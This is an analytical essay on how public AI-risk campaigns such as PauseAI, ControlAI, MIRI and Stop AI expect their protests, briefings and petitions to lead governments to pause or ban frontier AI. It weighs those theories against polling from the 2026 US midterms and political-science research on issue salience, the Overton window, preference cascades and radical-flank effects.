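# Theories of change stated by public-facing AI risk campaigns

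## The campaigns, their goals, and how to read a theory of change

Since 2023 a handful of organisations have campaigned in public to slow, pause or ban the development of the most capable AI systems, known in the field as frontier AI. They most fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. They believe that companies are racing to build it before anyone knows how to control it, which could cause human extinction. Each organisation also has an account of how its petitions, briefings or marches would lead governments to stop the work. Campaigners and their funders call such an account a theory of change, meaning a stated chain of causes from what a group does to the outcome it wants, with the assumptions behind each link.

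For most of the subject's history, people with this fear took it to researchers and officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest example of a group that changed its audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky soon abandoned that theory, and MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, MIRI turned to the public. MIRI (2024) explained that its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and that the public had taken the extinction argument more seriously than they expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the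 magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's leaders still thought campaigning would probably fail, but they thought every other plan they knew of looked worse.

Quiet work inside governments had also proved easy to undo. It had helped to produce President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety provisions of the EU's AI Act. But by November 2025, President Trump had rescinded the order and the EU was about to weaken and delay the Act, as the AI newsletter Transformer reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI's defence of its own campaign strategy, criticises the insiders more harshly. It argues that people who knew of the danger spent a decade playing it down to governments and the public, and so became the reason nobody dealt with it.

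### Who the campaigners are

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It is now a federation of volunteer chapters in more than 15 countries, and by its own count it had spent less than $600,000 by mid-2026. The federation includes PauseAI UK, led by the AI safety researcher Joseph Miller, but not PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore. The global body cut its remaining ties with PauseAI US in a 2026 post, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

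ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up, and holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as the most professionalised of the activist groups. Stop AI is at the opposite end. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024 after, according to PauseAI, that group's leaders refused to let them break the law in its name. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than people in every domain. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* found the group still committed to civil disobedience in early 2026.

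The other two organisations are better known for collecting signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to halt training for six months, but Silicon Valley ignored the request. In October 2025 it called for a ban on work towards superintelligence, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) listed Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety wrote the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has since taken a different approach from the other organisations. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, promotes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competition between states, with American leadership in AI as one of the aims.

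| Group | Founded | What it asks for | Main activity | Missing link it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | A global pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty | Volunteer chapters, protests, contact with politicians | Voters organised so that acting pays for a politician |
| PauseAI UK | Chapter of PauseAI | The same pause, run by an international agency; sooner, a UK law on AI liability | Protests, conferences, lobbying of MPs | Organisation to turn existing worry into lasting pressure |
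| PauseAI US | After the March 2023 letter | A treaty to pause frontier AI | Protests, grassroots lobbying of Congress, public criticism of AI company staff | A public mood that lags behind the stakes; for its director, the respectability of the work |
| ControlAI | 2023 | National bans on superintelligence, then an international agreement | Briefing lawmakers, advertising, work with video creators | Awareness among decision-makers and the public |
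| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters and petitions | None spelled out; the petitions imply a want of visible agreement across political camps |
| MIRI | 2000 | An international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI | Books, media appearances, policy memos | Political will in the major governments |
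| Stop AI | 2024 | A permanent worldwide ban on AGI | Civil disobedience, such as blocking office doors | 3.5% of the population in active peaceful protest |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Deterrence, nonproliferation and competition | Expert statements, strategy papers, lobbying | Governments that put the strategy into action |

The campaigns share a vocabulary but make different demands. PauseAI uses "pause" to mean a halt to training more capable systems until agreed safety conditions are met. Da Rui and Fournes, who wrote the organisation's fullest strategy statement, call the pause an instrument that they would trade for a better one. Stop AI offers no such conditions because it holds that no experiment could ever prove an AGI safe. Its written proposal would have governments destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, a system from 2023, which would include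 every leading model now on sale.

### Where each group thinks the process is stuck

ControlAI (2026) wrote in March that awareness of the extinction risk from AI "barely exists" among decision-makers. Its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the danger and leave the meeting as supporters. About half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to back its campaign. If ignorance is the obstacle, most of the work is informing people, so ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is to brief everyone relevant in the democratic process and ask each of them to take a public stance.

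PauseAI's leaders now think that politicians' lack of incentive to act on AI risk is a bigger problem than their ignorance of it. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, open *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026) with an imagined briefing in Brussels. An expert from ControlAI persuades a member of the European Parliament (MEP) that the risk is real, but the MEP does nothing. Acting would use up her political capital and set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and no constituent has ever written to her about the risk. Da Rui and Fournes say they encountered a real case in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. One politician's remark at the campaigners' own conference is weak evidence, but a volunteer in Australia described a similar experience in a comment beneath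 the essay. An MP's staff told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although he had seen polls showing that four-fifths of Australians were concerned.

PauseAI itself has not fully settled the matter. *Theory of Change*, on its website, still describes the core problem as politicians' lack of information and emotional insight. Both diagnoses can be true of different politicians, or of the same one in different years. ControlAI's success rate can't decide between them, because lawmakers give up little by signing a statement. Cases in which an informed lawmaker must give something up would be better evidence, and more of them should arise now. By the autumn of 2026, after a prominent resignation at Anthropic and calls from AI company heads for a slowdown, MIRI could write that the danger had at last become known in the policy world. If lack of knowledge was the obstacle, lawmakers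 should start making such sacrifices fairly soon. In the discussion under the essay, PauseAI's side conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency behind them, and kept its claim that they need one only for a lasting, binding and internationally coordinated pause.

Elmore, at PauseAI US, thinks the problem is that working on frontier AI is still a respectable career, partly because people who believe in the danger stay on good terms with those who do the work. On Liron Shapira's podcast, in an episode he titled *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she argued for naming such people. One commenter on the PauseAI split wrote that the phrase "AI capabilities researcher" still brings to mind the elite of technology and academia, when it should bring to mind "reckless". This is only part of PauseAI US's programme. A staff member, commenting on da Rui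 and Fournes's essay, agreed that joining an AI company is morally wrong, even for sales and design teams, but said the current priority was getting volunteers into the district offices of members of Congress.

Treaty advocates start from the rivalry between states. A country that stops alone gives up economic and strategic advantage without removing the danger, so PauseAI tells its supporters not to expect a local pause. The same reasoning applies to companies. In July 2026, demonstrators from a newer campaign, Stop the AI Race, marched on OpenAI and Anthropic. They demanded that the head of each major laboratory promise to pause if every other one credibly does the same. Sloan (2026) admired the elegance of this demand in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. Campaigns agree less about the order of events. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has individual countries legislate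 first and then build pressure for a treaty. Stop AI means to win in the United States and then turn to China and Russia. If the treaty advocates are right about rivalry, a campaign could inform its lawmakers, organise its voters and disgrace its opponents, and still find its government unwilling to sign before others do.

### Following a chain from activity to outcome

A theory of change is easiest to judge when laid out in four stages: the activity, its immediate result, the political result, and the final outcome. PauseAI US says its protests move the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can back without being thought extreme, and that this affects what elected officials think and do. The activity is the protest, and the immediate result is that more people find a pause reasonable to propose. This assumes that news of the protest reaches people who did not already agree and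 does not put them off. The political result is that officials support a pause, which assumes that the shift in public opinion influences them more than the industry's objections do. The stated theory stops at this stage. Reaching the final outcome, a halt to frontier training everywhere, also assumes that American officials can get China to agree.

ControlAI's main criticism of other people's plans is that they leave out the last stage. Its example is the work of organisations such as METR, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities. In ControlAI's account, the testers develop better tests, one day detect something alarming, inform a company or a government, and hope it acts. No step obliges anyone to act on the finding, so the hardest part of the problem is left to someone unnamed. The criticism is a good one, but it also applies to ControlAI's own Direct Institutional Plan, which has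 two steps: designing policies and persuading everyone relevant to take a stance on them. Even if a few hundred politicians take a stance, a law that binds AI companies still needs government time and has to get past party discipline and the industry's lobbyists, and neither step deals with those.

Simple arithmetic shows why the length of a chain matters. Suppose a campaign's plan has five links and each has a 70% chance of holding. If the links are independent, so that the success of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all five hold is

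0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. A plan whose every step is more likely than not to work will then fail five times in six. The sum also explains why the groups argue so much about bottlenecks. Raising one of the five links from 70% to 80% lifts the total only to 19%, whereas in a chain with one link at 10%, bringing that link up to 20% doubles the chance of success.

A second route to the same outcome raises the chance of success, and the fewer links the routes share, the more it helps. If two chains each have a 17% chance of success and share no links, the chance that at least one succeeds is 31%. That falls to 28% if they share the last two of their five links, and to 22% if only the first link differs. PauseAI claims two routes, a treaty and a halt in the supply of AI chips. It says the whole industry would stop if Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC or the toolmaker ASML did.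 But PauseAI would pursue that halt partly by lobbying the governments with leverage over those companies, so an unwilling government could block both routes.

The links are probably not independent. Voters alarmed enough to write to a politician are also more likely to reward one who acts. If the first link has a 70% chance of holding, and each later link has a 90% chance once the one before it has held, the chain succeeds 46% of the time. If a single cause, such as a frightening accident, makes all five links hold or fail together, the whole chain has the same 70% chance as any one link. But if each success rouses richer and better organised opponents, the chance is below the 17% for independent links.

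PauseAI UK has had this argument about one of its own plans. In one of its two scenarios for success, its protests keep doubling in size every seven months, a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens the country, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. A reader pointed out that the doubling alone, starting from the 300 or so who marched in February 2026, would bring out about 10,000 people by early 2029, so the rest would have to march because of the disaster. He put the chances of the growth, the disaster and the government's response at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller replied that 0.3 was a fairer figure for the disaster, and that the disaster and the response are far from independent, because a government is quite likely to respond once a disaster has happened. He gave no number for the response,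 but if it were 0.5, the product would be 7.5%, fifteen times the reader's estimate. Nearly all of that difference comes from judgements about an event the campaign does not control.

### Three tests for every link

Probabilities like these are guesses, but evidence about particular links can constrain them. Three questions apply to each mechanism in the following sections: Has anyone observed the link? Would the result have happened anyway? Does it happen in time?

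One link in the theory of change behind ControlAI's briefings is easy to observe, since anyone can count the lawmakers who sign after a meeting. The link from signatures to a binding law was still a hope when ControlAI published its results in March 2026.

It is harder to establish whether a result would have happened without the campaign. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter from about 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and a couple of months later Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Google, but also with Google having already planned to give access. Growth in membership raises a similar difficulty. PauseAI UK expects progress in AI to be its main source of recruits, and the more this is true, the less of its growth it can credit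 to its own work. Miller's answer is that donors should ask how much larger the protests become with the extra money.

Timing is the hardest test for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Miller draws hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But its founding committee met in 1787, Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, and full abolition took about three decades more. Miller prefers to measure the time left by AI progress, since he expects his group's membership to grow with it. He gave PauseAI UK a 20% chance of gathering 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society, or about 50% if it could employ ten staff. At the time, it could count on perhaps 100 people to turn up when asked.

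## Raising the salience of AI risk

PauseAI says that most people already want AI to slow down, and that governments have not acted partly because people underestimate how fast it is improving. It organises protests to change that, and reports that even small protests get good press coverage because the subject is new. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is broadly popular and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action.

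These campaigners want to raise what political scientists call issue salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters or politicians, regardless of which side they take. They argue that protests and advertisements bring press coverage, that coverage makes people give AI more weight when they vote, and that politicians who notice this will restrain AI companies.

### A view and its weight

Theorists of voting often treat a voter's choice as a matter of distance. Suppose a voter places herself and each candidate on a scale from 0 to 10 for every issue. She measures how far each candidate stands from her, multiplies each distance by the weight she gives that issue, and adds up the results:

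total for a candidate = Σ (weight of issue × distance on that issue)

The weights sum to 1, and she votes for the candidate with the smaller total.

Take a voter who favours a pause. She stands at 8 on AI, where 0 means no restrictions and 10 a permanent ban, and at 3 on the economy. Candidate A suits her on the economy (4) but would leave the AI companies alone (2). Candidate B shares her position on AI (8) but is far from her on the economy (7). If AI has weight *w* and the economy has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are

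A: 1 × (1 − *w*) + 6 × *w* = 1 + 5*w*

B: 4 × (1 − *w*) + 0 × *w* = 4 − 4*w*

and they are equal when *w* is one third.

| Weight on AI | A's total | B's total | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | A |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | B |

For example, a campaign could raise the weight a voter gives AI from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing her vote, but a further rise to 0.4 would change it. A poll asking whether she supports a pause would record a "yes" at every stage.

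Candidates can also change their positions. If A adopts her position on AI, the issue no longer separates the candidates and A wins her back at any weight below 1, so an issue can matter a great deal and still decide no votes. A smaller move can also be enough. At a weight of 0.4, A keeps her vote by moving from 2 to anything above 3.5, which might mean supporting a law that requires safety tests. Raising salience can therefore lead to a concession much smaller than the pause she wants.

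### How coverage reaches voters and policy

The classic evidence that the press affects how important people consider an issue comes from Chapel Hill, North Carolina. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters there to name the main issues, and coded the election coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they reported a correlation of 0.97 between the emphasis the media gave the major issues and the importance voters gave them. This correlation doesn't establish that the media influenced voters, since editors also follow their readers. To address that problem, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed volunteers edited newscasts over several days, in experiments described in *News That Matters* (1987). Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem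 came to rate it as more important. Both studies concern steady coverage, though, and a march that makes the news once gives people much less exposure to an issue.

Salience also helps to explain why policy can stand still for decades and then change quickly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that specialists in government and industry usually run a policy area, protected by its favourable public image. Policy changes when critics damage that image and take the issue to outside institutions, such as courts, local governments and other committees of Congress. Their main example is American nuclear power. They coded decades of press coverage and found that it had turned critical well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities ordered their last new reactor for a generation in 1978. That sequence is encouraging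 for campaigners, but construction costs were also rising and demand for electricity had slowed, so hostile coverage probably only partly explains why orders stopped.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why an industry might prefer to avoid public attention. Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, using newspaper coverage to gauge salience. Company managers generally got the rules they wanted, because few voters followed the issue and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers had less success on executive pay, which angered the public. They can regain their advantage when public attention fades, since officials and lobbyists settle the details of a law long after it makes headlines.

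The overall effect of public opinion on policy is harder to estimate. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies and found an effect in about three quarters of the relationships tested, with a stronger effect when the issue was salient. He later argued that such estimates are too high because scholars mostly study issues the public already cares about. Both points favour the campaigners' view that support for a pause will have little effect while few people give the issue much weight.

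### What the polls of 2026 measured

In a late September AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The question was about pace, though, and a person can think AI is developing too fast and still prefer job retraining to a pause.

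Very few Americans consider AI the most important political issue. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked voters an open-ended question in July about which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Economic issues drew 29%, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list. In an October poll for NBC News, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In April, 6% of the senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

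Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that asking for the "most important problem" mixes up how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Someone may always care about the economy but name it only in a recession. The question probably misses some concern about AI catastrophe, since most people who fear it expect it in the future. It can also miss concern strong enough to change a vote. The voter in the earlier example changes sides once AI's weight passes one third, when the economy still has nearly two thirds, so she would tell a pollster that the economy was her top issue.

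AI could therefore decide some votes even if it ranks low. But it can do so only if voters can tell the candidates apart on the issue. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, a higher share than for any of the other 11 policy areas in the survey by Daniller and colleagues.

### Whether AI moved votes in November 2026

Democrats won heavily in the midterms of 3 November, and opposition to data centres was prominent throughout the campaign. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Other trackers counted 41 measures and found nearly the same pattern. These results are strong evidence of what voters think about data centres but little evidence of how they chose a senator, because a ballot measure lets them vote on one issue without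 weighing it against others.

The exit polls disagree with the earlier surveys. In NBC's, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but voters also applied that description to many other issues, including government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%) and immigration enforcement (73%). About one voter in four told the Associated Press that AI data centres were crucial. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said in a webinar that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

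An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot explains some of this spread. OpenAI paid for the survey, which covered 1,952 registered voters just before the election. TrueDot asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and put the follow-up question only to those who said yes. In that half, 33% acknowledged an influence. Lundry thinks the 24-point gap reflects politeness, because people asked how much something mattered will give it some credit. In the same survey, 3% named data centres as their most important issue, placing it 14th of 15. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but that can't easily explain a difference between two random halves of one sample.

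None of these questions shows that anyone voted differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the most telling result, which is that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, like the voter in the example when AI's weight was 0.1.

Comparisons between candidates are weaker still. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That 87% is uninformative without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If nine in ten of all House Republicans were boosters, then boosters lost slightly less often than their colleagues. The record of the AI industry's super PACs, political committees that can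 spend without limit, has the same problem. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, as did their biggest general-election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but Republicans in general did badly that night.

Some evidence points the other way. Reason, which argues that data centres did matter, cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It explains that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so voters could not choose between them on the issue. This matches the model's prediction for when candidate A moves, though it is also possible that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to advertise on the issue.

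The behaviour of politicians is better evidence for the campaigns than the behaviour of voters. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that were tough on data centres, and PBS News, in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), expects stricter rules to follow. Before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's super PACs had also changed their tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. Culpepper's theory would predict this from an industry no longer protected by public inattention.

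The salience of AI led to a political response in 2026, though AI probably did not decide many races. PauseAI and its allies can take only limited credit for this response. Few of the campaigns for local measures were about the danger these groups warn of, and people would have been angry about electricity bills without them.

### Whether attention lasts

Anthony Downs gave the standard account of how attention fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). For years, only experts worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Discouraged or bored, they turn to a newer problem, and the old one gets only occasional attention for a long time. Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffered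 from it, if the arrangements that caused it benefited many people or a powerful few, and if the issue itself did not stay exciting for long.

Extinction risk from AI fits the account well. Nobody has yet suffered from it, and hundreds of millions of people use the products of the companies that a pause would restrain. Public attention has also already risen and faded once. The open letters and the TIME article of 2023 made news around the world, but three years later too few voters named AI for Pew to list it. It is too early to know how the larger wave of autumn 2026 will end.

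Campaigners reply that AI keeps improving and giving reporters something new to cover, whereas the problems Downs had in mind looked much the same from one year to the next. PauseAI UK relies on this when it expects AI progress to be its main source of recruits, and several groups expect accidents to have the same effect. Fear about jobs has grown. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year before. The campaigners seem right about the supply of news, but people can also get used to a technology that alarms them, particularly if each new model arrives without a disaster.

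Downs observed that agencies and programmes created at the height of public interest usually outlive it. On that view, campaigns need to hold attention only long enough to pass a law or build an organisation that will keep working on the issue after public interest fades. A binding international pause is a harder case, because negotiations could easily outlast public interest.

### What the attention settles on

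In 2026, public attention to AI focused mainly on household bills and data centres. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, found 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on what it calls tech accountability. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The 2026 advertisements most often tied data centres and Big Tech to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, while others talked about protecting children or AI systems that deny people health care. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills and 15% said harms from AI.

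The ballot measures suggest a reason. Lundry sorted them by type and found that opposition averaged 81% on measures about whether people wanted data centres in their area, and 51% on those about a general procedure for approving large projects. In a poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. People resist what they can picture near their homes, and extinction by a system that nobody has built, or a treaty to prevent it, is much harder to picture there.

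Politicians will try to satisfy the complaint they hear. If voters are angry about their electricity bills, a governor can satisfy them by requiring a data centre to pay for its own power plant, and the company will still train the same model on the same chips. Local bans may slow the construction of computing capacity somewhat, but a developer can look for another town, and some towns want the investment.

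The writer Anton Leicht and Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, both described this danger in Transformer's report. Leicht expects other grievances to take over a mass movement and lead it to adopt misguided proposals. Nguyen cited the dispute over data centres' water use as a case where people worried about AI safety and their potential allies disagree about the facts. De Simone replied that PauseAI US welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever first worried them about AI. That condition helps inside the organisation, which can turn people away, but it doesn't bind the candidates and advertisers who decide what the wider public hears.

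People do seem to have a broader fear of AI, even if they do not vote on it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a highly important aim for the government, about as many as said the same of protecting workers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that general anxiety about AI affects how people see the facilities. If Persily is right, the campaigns have an audience that is already uneasy but has so far had only the facilities to vote against. They would still have to persuade it to give weight to the danger of AI itself.

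### Restraint or a race

Attention may also produce the opposite of what the campaigns want. A government that believes AI will be immensely powerful has reason both to fear it and to get it before its rivals do. Baumgartner and Jones found both effects in the history of nuclear power. Excitement in the 1940s and 1950s created the alliance that ran the industry, including a federal commission whose duties extended to promoting the technology. Criticism in the 1970s broke up that alliance. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American alarm led to a new space agency and a race to the Moon.

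AI has its own example, though it involves a few founders and investors rather than the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AGI, had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate it. Altman said Yudkowsky's efforts interested many people in building AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and were critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

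PauseAI accepts part of the objection, since its case for an international pause assumes that well-informed politicians may refuse to stop alone. In 2026, for example, President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, as the risk of losing control of AI became a more pressing public concern, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

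The campaigns' fuller answer is that the effect of raising awareness depends on what people learn. Someone who hears only that AI will be powerful may want to win the race to build it, but nobody gains from winning if the winner can't control the result. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this argument in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. American opinion currently leans their way. Eight in ten adults rate human control as a highly important aim of AI policy, while slightly under half say the same of competition with China. But a president might weigh the two aims differently. The argument against racing also requires believing that no country could control the technology in time. A government that thinks its own companies might manage it can accept every warning about its rivals and keep racing.

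## Widening the range of policies politicians will consider

Politicians who fear AI still have to judge which policies they can support without losing their seats. In 2023, very few would have risked proposing a worldwide halt to frontier AI. The campaigns say part of their work is to make such proposals safe for politicians to make, and they usually call this moving the Overton window.

### Overton's idea and the popular version

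Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, came up with the Overton window to explain what think tanks do. He never wrote the idea down, according to The New Republic. After he died in 2003, his colleague Joseph Lehman gave it its name and taught it to other right-leaning think tanks.

Overton arranged the possible policies on a subject along a line, from the most government intervention to the least. For AI, the line might run from a permanent ban, through licences and compulsory safety tests, to no rules. At any one time, only the policies along one stretch of the line are politically acceptable. *‘The Overton Window’* (Lehman, 2010) defines these as the policies that officeholders believe they can support without losing the next election.

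Lehman thinks politicians rarely move the window themselves. In his view, society changes first, then politics, then policy, and the policies that last have strong social movements behind them. He thinks Prohibition failed because the movement that won it was too weak to keep it. He also warned that politicians who vote for something outside the window may lose their seats, and wrote that the 2010 elections would show whether this would happen to supporters of that year's health care law. Democrats lost 63 House seats that November, though the weak economy also hurt them, and the law survived later attempts to repeal it. A campaign that cares more about a policy than about its allies' careers might accept such losses.

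In the popular version of the Overton window, activists demand something extreme so that a milder demand looks reasonable. The extreme proposal can be a bad one, and the activists need not want it. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls this a "mutant strain" and compares it to a cinema that sells an absurdly large drink so that customers will think the medium is sensible. In Overton's own version, advocates want their proposal to become law and try to persuade people that it is good, as supporters of same-sex marriage did in the early 1990s, when almost no politician would join them.

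PauseAI and ControlAI are closer to Overton's idea, since they ask for the policies they want. Some supporters of a pause also make the tactical argument that weaker rules will be easier to pass once a pause is a serious option. At least three mechanisms could produce this effect.

### Contrast, permission and cascades

One way to widen the range is through contrast, where a bold demand changes how people judge a modest one. California may be an example. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, undergo annual audits and be able to shut their models down. AI companies fought the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that mostly requires companies to be open about their safety practices. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look mild, but ordinary bargaining explains the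 outcome about as well, because the legislature had learned what the governor would not accept and left it out.

Another mechanism is permission, since a politician may be willing to say something only after someone her voters or colleagues respect has said it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A minister who raised the same dangers could then cite him. Who can give this permission depends on the audience, and a Republican senator might get more protection from criticism by citing Steve Bannon than by citing any scientist.

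The third is a preference cascade. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people often hide opinions they expect others to punish, so everyone overestimates support for the status quo. When a few people speak out, speaking becomes less risky for the next few. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised even the dissidents who led them.

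In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose ten legislators privately favour a ban on superintelligence, and each will say so publicly once enough colleagues have. The table shows three such groups. No legislator's threshold differs by more than one from that of her counterpart in group A.

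| Group | Thresholds of the ten legislators | Number speaking out after each round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 1, and no more |
| C | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 4, 5, and no more |

In group A, the legislator with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. In group B, nobody is willing to go second. In group C, five legislators speak and the process stops because the sixth wants six colleagues to speak before her. A secret ballot would show unanimous support for the ban in all three groups.

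A respected outsider's endorsement can restart a stalled cascade. If the legislators in group B treat it as equal to one colleague's, the three with a threshold of 2 will speak as soon as the first legislator has, and the other six will follow. This is encouraging for campaigners, since one well-chosen signature could matter more than a thousand others. But their work is very hard to evaluate because nobody can see the thresholds. Campaigners with one supporter in parliament can't tell whether they need one more endorsement or twenty.

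A cascade also needs people who already agree in private. If only four of the ten legislators favoured a ban, a cascade could produce at most four public endorsements, and the campaign would have to persuade the other six.

### What studies of radical flanks found

Researchers have tested contrast mostly by studying the radical flank effect, the effect, helpful or harmful, of a movement's radical wing on support for its moderate wing. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two invented groups from the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, and described the second, moderate group identically to everyone.

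In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 points when the first group used violent tactics and 69.3 when it was peaceful. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a shorter scale. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Violent or disruptive tactics in the animal rights experiment also reduced support for the group that used them by almost a full point, four times the moderate group's gain.

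The most important result for AI campaigns is that extreme demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, while extreme tactics did. PauseAI and ControlAI make far-reaching demands but use peaceful methods, so the study gives little reason to think that their calls for a pause or a ban make milder proposals more popular. It can't rule this out, because the researchers measured support for organisations, whereas the Overton window concerns policies. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may make a contrast effect more likely.

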